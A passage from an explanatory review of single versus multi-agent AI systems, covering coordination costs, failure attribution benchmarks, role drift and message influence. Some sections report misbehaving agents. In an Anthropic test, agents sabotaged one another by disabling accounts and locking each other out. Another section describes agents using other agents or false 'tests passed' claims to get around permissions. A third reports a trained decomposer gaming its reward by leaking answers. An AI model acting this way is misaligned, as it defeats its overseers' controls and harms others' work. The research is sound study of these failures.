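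The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted ten losses. In the two clear cases where it predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these cases, using 5.5 times the tokens, but still lost in the other.

Much of the loss came from that token limit, which was four times what the single agent needed in most conversations. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of its average loss. The design was also seriously flawed because only the database agent could see the tool descriptions, so the orchestrator planned changes without knowing which tools existed or what information they needed. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written.

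In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised that share to 72%, or 13 of 18 orders. Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change, so their result is strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against centralised teams in general. The trial also shows that separating roles can hide information a planner needs.

### Waiting, conflicting edits and the limits of speed

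Even a well-divided job has parts that must wait for others. Suppose one agent needs 60 minutes for the booking page, and 30 of those minutes consist of work that several agents could do at the same time. Five agents could finish that half in six minutes, but the other 30 minutes remain, so the job takes 36 minutes instead of 60. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the largest possible speedup for $N$ workers when a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel:

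$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

| Share that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this limit with teams of up to five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had 20 programming tasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. In the most divisible version, 18 tasks were independent. In another version, ten tasks formed a chain in which each task depended on the one before. In the least divisible version, 16 tasks depended on others.

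Dividing the work helped most when most tasks were independent, but even then the teams stayed below Amdahl's limit overall. On the least divisible jobs, teams with assigned tasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent to finish 1.13 times as fast.

The experiment also compared tasks that the researchers assigned beforehand with tasks that the agents chose while working.

| | Assigned beforehand | Chosen by the agents |
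|---|---|---|
| Typical speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Typical number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Typical extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the team took about 14% longer than one agent. Agents that chose their own tasks sometimes edited the same file at the same time, so one agent's version silently replaced another's. They also rewrote files another agent had finished, or started a function before the functions it needed existed. They sent more messages, and in some rounds they discussed who should do what without finishing any task.

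Letting agents choose their tasks reduced waiting. When assignments are fixed, a slow agent holds up every agent that needs its result, but if agents can choose, a faster one can take over tasks that no agent has started. The time saved was small compared with the time lost to the conflicts.

These results favour fixed assignments, but the researchers knew every dependency when they assigned the tasks. A planner agent would work from the village hall's specification, and nothing in it shows that the calendar rejects new entries. The planner's fixed assignments could therefore be wrong from the start, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harm that would do.

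Adding agents partway through isn't an obvious remedy either. Mieczkowski and colleagues quote the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which takes its title from Brooks's book, reports that each agent used the fewest tokens when about eight agents built an application together. But the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, and each agent has less to do in a larger team, so the result isn't a reason to use eight.

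### Agents that divide the work themselves

Anthropic also measured how well up to 80 agents combined their code in its game-building test, in which assigned roles and a designated chief executive made little difference. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all the agents shared a forum and a code store. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged into the main program. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of code in an agent's files that other agents had written.

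Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Groups running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of shared code.

Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts as long as the plan doesn't change. If the hall manager later asks for all times on the site to be shown in local time, the change affects files that belong to many agents, and somebody has to coordinate them. A high merge rate doesn't show that a group could coordinate such a change. It also doesn't show that the product is good, since all the games were bad.

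Agents with incompatible instructions can sabotage one another as well as overwrite one another's files. In another Anthropic test, three agents each had to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for example by disabling accounts. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. A change of plan that reaches only part of a team could accidentally create the same kind of conflict.

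Self-chosen work did better in Anthropic's search for security flaws, where 45 agents with identical prompts came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked independently, each on a part of the code it had been told to search. Both used Mythos Preview:

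| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| Coordinating group | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |

The group seems to have needed only a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the independent agents were restricted to that code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when only flaws in the core code are counted. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find. Testing independent agents with the same freedom but no forum would show how much the coordination added.

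The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will be the better approach in future.

The type of job probably explains why free choice worked here and failed in the programming experiment. Two agents that search the same file waste tokens, but neither damages the other's work. An agent can also follow a promising lead without waiting for another agent's result.

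### Replacing one part

Replacing the model behind one role can make a team perform much worse, even though fixed roles should make the swap easy. Kim and colleagues tested this on web research. Among the centralised teams, one that ran entirely on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37%, and one that ran entirely on GPT-5 scored 34%. A team with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator and GPT-5 as subagents scored only 17%, although each model had filled both roles in its own team.

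Seven mixed centralised teams scored on average 12.6 points below a team made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixing models in decentralised teams changed the score by between −6 and +6 points. This may be because every agent in a decentralised team works on the whole job, so less depends on how well one model interprets another's instructions. The exact gaps are uncertain because the results come from single combinations and the paper gives two different scores, 32% and 43%, for its all-Claude centralised team.

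Jiang and colleagues did find several good mixed teams, but they did so by testing many pairs, which is much more work than replacing a single part.

A new model may even need a different team design. *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (2026) found no design that was best for every model it tested. Checking a replacement also takes more than one run. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks and found that, of the tasks each system solved, it solved fewer than half consistently across runs. If a developer changes the planner and one more task succeeds, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

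A single agent can also have replaceable parts, since a developer can edit one of its skills without changing the others. The edit also needs testing, because the agent may respond to the new instructions in unexpected ways, but the developer doesn't have to preserve a message format between agents.

### When to fix roles

No experiment described here directly tests adaptation to a new plan by changing the specification halfway through a job and comparing fixed roles, self-chosen roles and a single agent. Until someone runs that test, the best guide is how the parts of a job depend on one another and how early anyone can identify those dependencies.

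Fixing roles beforehand makes sense when the developer knows the dependencies and expects them to stay the same, as with a monthly report that always draws on the same sources. It also makes sense when a step must never be skipped, such as the village hall's testing, or when most agents shouldn't have some kind of access, such as the ability to issue refunds, which only one agent should have. If some agents are slow, the others can take over unstarted tasks, as long as only one agent at a time can claim a given task or edit a given file.

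Agents can choose their own work when the pieces are independent, nobody knows beforehand where the useful results are, and a separate check can reject bad ones. Searches for security flaws, suppliers or relevant research papers fit this description. A developer still has to give the agents a way to see what the others have already covered.

When each step of a job may change the next, one agent is better than several with assigned roles, at least at the start. The booking page is such a job at first, because the calendar's limits affect nearly everything else. One agent could investigate the calendar, decide how the page will store bookings and write the parts that everything else depends on. If the remaining work can then be split into independent parts, that agent can give separate files to subagents, with a rule that they report any discovery affecting the shared design to it before anyone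 continues.

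## Transparency: tracing a failure to its source

When a job is divided into roles, an investigator can look for the source of a failure in each agent's work separately. Suppose a team of agents writes booking software for a village hall, and it lets two choirs book the same hour. The investigator can check whether the planner's task list includes the rule about double bookings. If it does, she checks the engineer's code and then the tester's report. At each handoff she compares what the agent received with what it produced, which she can do without knowing how the underlying model works.

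A single agent's trace also contains a plan, code and tests, but they sit among abandoned attempts, and the plan may have changed several times without a clear final version. A developer can fix much of this by telling the agent to save a task list before coding and a test report when it finishes. Agents in a team have to write something down even without such an instruction, because they have no other way to pass on their work.

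### What permissions rule out

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. Suppose the tester agent can open the booking page in a browser but can't change the code or the live list of bookings. The software enforces this limit, as it does for Claude Code's search subagent. If bookings vanish from the live list overnight, the investigator can rule out the tester without reading its trace.

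A single agent that builds, tests and publishes the page needs all of these permissions at some point. Its developer can switch them on and off between stages, or require a person to approve each publication. Separate agents make the limits easier to set up and check, whether or not the agents are better at their roles.

The protection has gaps. A developer may deny an agent the file-editing tool but let it run commands, which can also change files. An agent that lacks a permission can also ask another agent that has it to act. If the engineer writes "all tests passed, please publish" and the publishing agent believes it, the engineer has in effect published the page. Permissions also don't prevent mistakes within an agent's own job, such as the planner leaving a rule out of a task list.

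### Four agents that grade essays

*Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) compared a single agent with a team at grading essays, where a readable record should be useful because students and teachers may want to dispute a grade. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, graded 450 essays by American secondary school students on a scale of 1 to 6. The single agent received the full marking guide and returned a score with its reasons.

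In the team, one agent judged content, another structure and a third language, and each had instructions to ignore the other aspects. A fourth agent, the chairman, read their reports and set the final score. It had to give a 1 if any specialist did, and no more than a 3 if any specialist gave a 2.

Idowu and Almasoud measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

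$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that received score $i$ from people and score $j$ from the model. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if people and the model each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

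| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, marking guide only | 0.566 | 0.592 |
| Agreement, guide and 12 graded examples | 0.717 | 0.745 |
| Exact matches, marking guide only | 49.1% | 47.6% |
| Exact matches, guide and 12 graded examples | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Model calls per essay | 1 | 4 |

The 12 examples, two for each score, raised agreement by about 0.15 in both arrangements, about five times the gain from using a team.

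With the examples, the team matched the human score on 257 essays and the single agent matched it on 243. The team matched 21 more of the essays that people had scored 1 or 2 than the single agent did, and 7 fewer of those scored 3 or 4. Both did poorly on the best essays, each matching only 9 of the 29 that people had scored 5 or 6.

Idowu and Almasoud attribute the team's success with weak essays to the chairman's rules, under which one bad score pulls down the whole grade. They suggest the single agent did better on middling essays because it could let good organisation make up for a limited vocabulary. But a single agent could also score content, structure and language separately and then apply the chairman's rules, all in one call. They didn't test this, so the team's gain may come from the rules rather than from using separate agents.

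In their summary, Idowu and Almasoud call the single agent's decisions a "black box" and the team "more auditable". The claim has some merit, because a teacher who disagrees with a grade of 1 can see that it came from the language agent and dispute that score alone. She can also check whether the chairman followed its rules. This check is useful because Idowu and Almasoud call the rules deterministic but gave them to the chairman as instructions, which a model can fail to follow. A few lines of code would apply the rules reliably, though a chairman would still have to choose the score when the rules leave it open.

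Nobody tested whether teachers understood the team's grades better or corrected more of the wrong ones. Idowu and Almasoud acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the quality or usefulness of the explanations.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, used the record of each step to identify which agent was at fault. Three agents in sequence answered 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic reviewed the result and could change it before giving the final answer.

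Because every agent gives a letter, a program can compare each letter with the correct one. If the critic is right, nobody gets the blame. If the critic is wrong, the rule works as follows:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

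Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. The planner answers D. The executor changes the answer to B, which counts as a repair. The critic then changes it to A to fix a supposed flaw, which counts as a harm. The rule attributes the failure to the critic because the executor had already repaired the planner's mistake.

The rule only works if the correct answer is known, so a developer can use it to test a team on questions with known answers, but not to find out which agent to distrust on a live job. Barrak acknowledges this and suggests substitutes for the known answer, such as automated tests or another agent that checks the answer. Those can be wrong, and if a checker rejected a correct answer, a developer following the rule would blame an agent that did nothing wrong.

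The records also show how often each model repaired or harmed the answer it received:

| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, but a model's repair rate may depend on which model came before it. Barrak ran only eight of the 27 possible line-ups, and none paired Gemini as executor with GPT-4o as planner, the model that made the most mistakes in that role. Going by the planners' error rates, about 11% of the answers that reached Gemini as executor were wrong, compared with 18% for Claude and 23% for GPT-4o. The paper doesn't make clear whether the repair rates are shares of all answers. If they are, Gemini's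 low rate partly reflects how few mistakes it received. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is more convincing, since GPT-4o had more mistakes to repair.

It is also unclear which Claude model was used. The section on the choice of models names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, but the tables and results name Claude Sonnet 4.

Barrak compared this traced pipeline with single models and with an untraced pipeline, in which each agent passed on only the question and its current answer. AGIEval contains questions from standardised exams, PythonIO contains programming problems and LogiQA contains logic problems. The "as planner" column, derived from the planners' error rates, gives the share of questions a model answered correctly when it went first in a traced pipeline.

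| Model and test | Alone | As planner | Three copies, untraced | Three copies, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 43.7% | 59.5% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, PythonIO | 69.3% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, LogiQA | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude, AGIEval | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Claude, PythonIO | 53.5% | 96.1% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude, LogiQA | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
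| Gemini, AGIEval | 92.4% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini, PythonIO | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini, LogiQA | 84.5% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

The paper's most striking result is the rise from 61.4% to 97.6% for three copies of Claude on PythonIO, which Barrak credits to structured handoffs. The planner column casts doubt on that explanation. Claude answered about 96% of the questions correctly as planner, before any handoff, compared with 53.5% of the same questions when it worked alone. Handoffs can't explain that difference, but a change in the prompt or in how the program read the letter from the model's reply could.

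The later agents did raise accuracy in one case. On AGIEval, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.5% as planner to 77.2% by the end of the traced pipeline. But that pipeline called the model three times, and Barrak didn't compare it with a single GPT-4o agent given three attempts.

The best single model was hard to beat. Compared with one Gemini alone, three copies of Gemini in the traced pipeline answered three more AGIEval questions correctly, two more LogiQA questions and the same number of PythonIO questions. The line-up that Barrak recommends tied with Gemini alone on two tests and scored slightly lower on LogiQA, at 83.8%. (For two copies of Gemini followed by GPT-4o, the paper gives the LogiQA score as 82.28% in a table and 85.51% in the text.) Traced pipelines cost about two to three times as much as single models. The typical wait was about 2 seconds in light setups and 20 to 25 seconds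 in heavier ones.

These results give little reason to expect a traced team to be more accurate than a strong single model. The team's main benefit is its record, which shows developers which stage to improve. On AGIEval, for example, GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time as planner, compared with 7.4% for Gemini, so replacing GPT-4o in that role is an obvious improvement.

### Kinds of failure

In most jobs, the output of a step can be partly right, so somebody has to read it and judge what went wrong. A task list for a booking page, for example, can be mostly right but lack one rule. The MAST taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025) helps by dividing the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds in three groups. The kinds include disobeying the task specification, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and repeating a step.

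To check that people would apply the categories in the same way, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If annotators agreed on 94% of their judgements and chance alone would give 50%, kappa would be $0.44/0.5 = 0.88$. That is high agreement, though 15 traces is a small sample. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model apply the categories to more traces. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the resulting dataset has 1,600 traces.

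MAST describes what went wrong in a run as a whole, so it can't be used to check whether an investigator has found the step that failed. Finding that step seems harder than identifying the kind of failure. *VERSE* (2026), which covers programming runs by a single agent, reports that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step, so its method replays recorded commands to locate the fault.

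The categories also reflect the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agents in each of these teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context instead, some of MAST's failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, can't occur. Other failures appear that MAST doesn't include, such as when an agent has a useful ability that the rest of the team never discovers.

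A single agent can also repeat a step or disobey a specification, so counting these failures in teams doesn't show that teams have more of them than single agents do.

### Finding the agent and the step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for locating failures. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built ones. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and the model being tested has to identify both from the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original accuracy at identifying the step was 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

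The same paper warns that such scores can mislead because the marked steps may tend to fall at the same positions. Suppose the decisive mistake is in the first step in 20% of runs. A program that always answers "step 1" would be right 20% of the time without reading the log, so a model that scores 25% would have gained only five points from reading it. The paper therefore reports how much a model's accuracy exceeds that of a guess based on position.

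Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with Who&When in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Its logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read. In the booking example, the log would show that the engineer's code allows double bookings, but not whether the engineer saw the rule. The researchers judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, developers couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from such logs.

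They then collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, the agents' instructions and the software needed to run each system again. The investigator was itself an agent, which could search the trace before giving its answer. The table shows its average accuracy:

| What the investigator had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
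| Complete trace, the correct answer and the ability to rerun | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete trace and the ability to rerun, without the correct answer | 60.6% | 27.6% |

"Component" here means an agent or, in a single-agent system, a part such as planning or tool use. Saving the inputs nearly doubled the accuracy at finding the step, which is a good reason to record them. But even with everything available, the investigator named the wrong step two times out of three.

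Human experts also disagreed about the step. Chen and colleagues measured the experts' agreement before the experts discussed unclear cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. A reasonable person might therefore defend some of the investigator's wrong answers.

The answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose the planner drops the rule about double bookings, the engineer follows the task list, and the tester approves the page, although its job includes checking the page against the specification. Under Barrak's approach, the planner would be at fault, because its mistake came first and no other agent repaired it. Chen and colleagues would blame the tester, because the team could still have recovered until the tester missed the fault. Both answers are useful, because a developer who fixes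 only one of these agents leaves the other's fault in place. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues against insisting on one cause, and introduces a benchmark of 289 runs in which experts can give different attributions and explain them.

Another approach is to create the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step and introduces an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure, so every labelled error has been shown to cause the failure. This method has produced 12,326 failed runs. The weakness is that an artificial error may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

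*AgenTracer* (2025) uses similar methods to produce training data for a small model that specialises in finding failures. On Who&When it outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18%.

### Testing a suspected cause

The village hall's investigator can rerun the job with the missing rule restored, but one success isn't enough to show that the rule's absence caused the failure, because agents' behaviour varies between runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines failures in which software between the model and a tool may have changed the model's request. In 29 of 53 cases where the request hadn't changed, having the model redo a step was enough to make the run succeed.

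She should therefore rerun the job with the original task list too, and compare the success rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{corrected step}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{original step})$$

Suppose 6 of 20 runs prevent double bookings with the original list, because the engineer sometimes adds the rule without being told to, and 18 of 20 do so with the corrected list. The correction then raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the missing line mattered but doesn't explain why the planner left it out.

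The trace may also omit the place where the fault occurred. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, a model that read the whole log at once attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model. Some of those failures came from the software that carried requests to the tools, but the log didn't show what each layer of that software had received. An investigator who reads only the agents' messages could blame the engineer agent for a command it wrote correctly. A single agent's trace has the same gap, because its requests also pass through such software.

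### Are teams easier to debug?

Advocates of agent teams expect faults to be easier to find when each agent has a limited job. No known study tests this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and a team and comparing how often an investigator finds the fault.

The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark includes one single-agent system and two kinds of team. These are the results when the investigator had the complete trace and the correct answer and could rerun the system:

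| System | Failed runs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, a single agent | 44 | 63.6% | 34.1% |
| Captain-Agent, a team assembled for each job | 85 | 68.2% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles | 91 | 68.1% | 33.0% |

With only 44 single-agent runs, the gap in naming the component amounts to about two runs, and accuracy at finding the step is practically the same. The table therefore provides no evidence that roles make faults easier to find. It isn't a fair test, though, partly because SWE-Agent repaired software while the teams answered questions that mostly required research.

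*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) offers weak evidence in the other direction. It leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", meaning that accuracy is close to the maximum. However, it gives no figure, and naming the responsible agent is trivial when there is only one.

A fair test could introduce the same fault into both arrangements, for example by deleting the rule about double bookings from the plan. Investigators who don't know what was missing would then look for the cause, and the researchers would record their accuracy and speed. The single agent should also save a task list and a test report, so that the comparison doesn't just measure the benefit of written documents.

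## Transparency: whether roles and messages explain the output

An investigator who finds the faulty step may still not know why the agent went wrong. In the village hall's booking software, the planner left the rule about double bookings out of its task list and wrote that the database would prevent them. If that was the real reason, the planner should include the rule once it is told that the database can't prevent double bookings. If not, it may leave the rule out again and give a different explanation.

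### What a team has to put into words

Advocates of specialised agents give two reasons why dividing the work makes the causes of an output easier to see. First, a narrow job limits what an agent should do, so a person can predict its behaviour and notice departures. A tester that starts redesigning the calendar stands out, whereas redesigning it would be an ordinary step for a single agent doing all the work. Second, agents with separate contexts have to write down whatever one needs from another, which a single model can leave unstated.

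The second argument is partly right. In a team with no shared files or other side channels, the messages are a complete record of what each agent received from the others. If the engineer receives only the task list, for example, everything the planner contributed to the code went through that list. A single model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to be complete, because the network computes its answer from the question as well as the reasoning and may use steps that the reasoning leaves out.

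Dividing the work between agents makes the messages between them readable, but those messages don't show why the planner wrote that particular list, or which lines of it influenced the engineer's code. Each agent is still a network whose computation nobody can read directly.

A message can also omit or change an important part of an earlier instruction. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives examples from programming agents. The instruction "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files", and permission to inspect a project becomes permission to edit its live configuration. Each later message looks reasonable by itself, so a reader notices the change only by comparing the message with the original instruction.

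Some software doesn't keep every message. Orogat and colleagues built the same trip planner in several frameworks for agent teams. In LangGraph, where the developer sets the steps beforehand, they could retrieve every prompt. CrewAI, where agents with roles delegate to one another, was harder to inspect because they couldn't retrieve the internal prompts that carried out the delegation. The CrewAI version also used seven model calls instead of four and about 19 times as many input tokens.

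The records of a multi-agent system may attribute a message to the wrong role. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts 36 reported problems with roles. In six of them, the log or chat history stored the wrong role, even where the run was correct. One user of the AutoGen framework found that it had recorded messages from the agent representing the user as messages from the assistant. Role problems made up only 3.8% of the issues in the study, but an investigator who relies on the recorded names should check them.

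### Agents that leave their roles

An agent's role helps people predict what it will do only if the agent keeps to that role. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a trace of a team answering a medical question. The "mathematician" argued from the patient's poor absorption of fat and chose lipase, an enzyme that digests fat. The "historian" repeated the argument and the answer. The job titles would not have helped anyone predict either contribution, which fits the earlier finding that role labels do not change accuracy.

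Role drift happens when an agent takes over work that belongs to another role, for example when a verifier begins to plan. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) measured it in teams of ten or twelve agents, including a planner, a retriever, a verifier and an executor. An automated judge decided whether each turn's output fitted the agent's role. The table gives the share of turns with fitting output on a test of office workflows.

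| Team | Role prompts alone | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents on one model | 72.6% | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| Ten agents on different models | 69.7% | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| Twelve agents on different models | 67.4% | 78.2% | 93.5% |

When agents were given only role prompts, they were out of role in more than a quarter of their turns. In a pilot analysis, the further a turn departed from the agent's own role, the more it resembled the work of another role (a correlation of 0.76).

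ATC, the researchers' own remedy, checks each message before the other agents see it and has a model rewrite any message that exceeds the sender's role. In the largest team, it also raised success on the office tasks from 59.2% to 76.4%. The scores for staying in role need more caution, because rewriting messages to fit the role descriptions is likely to raise the scores given by a judge that checks for the same fit, and no human judges checked the scores in the main comparison.

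Rewriting also creates a problem for transparency. If the verifier started planning because it had found a gap in the plan, the corrected message may no longer mention it. The trace looks more orderly but shows less of what the verifier produced. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter could hide uncertainty or alternative views. A developer who uses one should save both the draft and the released message.

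Training can also cause role drift. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two small teams with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. In one team, a "decomposer" split a question into sub-questions and a much weaker "solver" answered them. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, to 55%. Meanwhile, the share of sub-questions that already contained the correct answer rose from 14% to 60%. When the researchers added a penalty for leaving the role, accuracy rose by only 5.7 points. On average over three runs, the penalty removed 86% of the apparent gain.

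In the other team, a "reader" had to answer yes-or-no questions from a passage the system had looked up. To find out whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passage placed both in California, and the altered one moved Mount Diablo to Nevada. Before training, the reader followed the altered passages 86% of the time. After training, it did so 54% or 59% of the time (the paper gives both figures). A reader that ignored the passages would score about 51%.

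A person could catch the first team's drift by reading the trace, because the sub-questions contain the answers. Reading the second team's trace would not help, because the question, the passage and an answer that agrees with it look the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or from its training. The only way to tell is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

To build their penalty, Cao and colleagues needed a measure of what a role does to a model. They compare the probability of each possible next token $v$, given the text so far $h$, under the role's instructions and under neutral ones:

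$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid h, \text{role}) - \log p(v \mid h, \text{neutral})$$

If the role's instructions raise a token's probability from 10% to 20%, $u$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and if they make no difference, it is zero. During training, the penalty keeps these values close to where they started, apart from shifts that affect every token equally.

A developer could use the same formula to test a role label by replacing "you are a senior tester" with a neutral instruction and computing $u$ along the trace. This would show where the label affects the text, even when the final verdict stays the same, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. The drift results come from models with at most seven billion parameters, so they show that training can cause drift but not how common drift is in commercial teams.

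### Changing a message to see what follows

An experimenter can test whether a message influenced a result by changing only the message and running the receiving agent again. Gong, Zhang and colleagues did this with pairs of agents in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026). One agent drafted an answer. The other received the draft and its own evidence, such as text passages or a description of a database, and gave the final answer. The researchers hid the draft, showed it or reversed its conclusion, using five receiving models and five tests.

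The receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence in 2,667 cases. Showing it the sender's draft made 297 of these answers (11.1%) wrong, and the share reached 32% for the worst combination of model and test. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the spoiled answers and found that the receiver had adopted the sender's particular wrong answer in 77, so the draft had done more than distract it. Reversing the draft's conclusion moved accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations they tried.

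They also tried labelling the message as unverified tool output, or giving no source, instead of presenting it as another agent's work. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking several facts, the receiver abandoned correct answers about as often as before. The sample on a second test was too small to show whether the label made a difference. Telling the receiver to give priority to its own evidence didn't help either.

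These results partly support those who argue that agent teams are legible. Messages change what the next agent produces, so they are worth reading, but the receiver's account of its answer may still mislead. In one example, the receiver cited the correct evidence and then gave the sender's wrong answer. Someone who read only the reply would assume the answer was based on the cited evidence.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how one agent's written rationale affects another agent's output. A "reasoner" proposed an answer with a rationale. A "verifier" received the evidence, the answer and the rationale, then returned a final answer and a judgement on whether the evidence supported it. Both agents ran on a DeepSeek model. Zhang and Wu varied only the rationale, across 400 questions from three collections. The table shows how often each change to the original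 rationale altered the verifier's output, as a range across the three collections.

| Change to the rationale | Judgement of support changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3–14% | 1–3% |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| A key name, date or other fact replaced | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Altered to imply a different answer | 35–51% | 9–30% |

Removing the rationale almost never changed the verifier's final answer, although a person who reads the trace, where the rationale comes before the answer, may well conclude that one led to the other. The design partly explains this result, because the verifier had already received the reasoner's answer. When the researchers withheld that answer on one collection, false rationales changed the verifier's answers more often, though they still had a much larger effect on its judgement of support.

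The results also depended on the verifier's instructions. The figures in the table are for a verifier instructed to check the rationale. When it was instructed to judge only whether the evidence supported the answer, false rationales changed 10–22% of the judgements.

A one-word verdict from a verifier can be ambiguous. Zhang and Wu replaced a fact in the rationale for each of 100 questions, then asked the verifier for separate judgements. It judged the answer supported in 90% of cases, the rationale faithful to the evidence in 12%, and the answer and rationale together supported in 12%. "Unsupported" in a trace could therefore mean that the answer is wrong or that only the explanation is wrong. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by requesting separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale.

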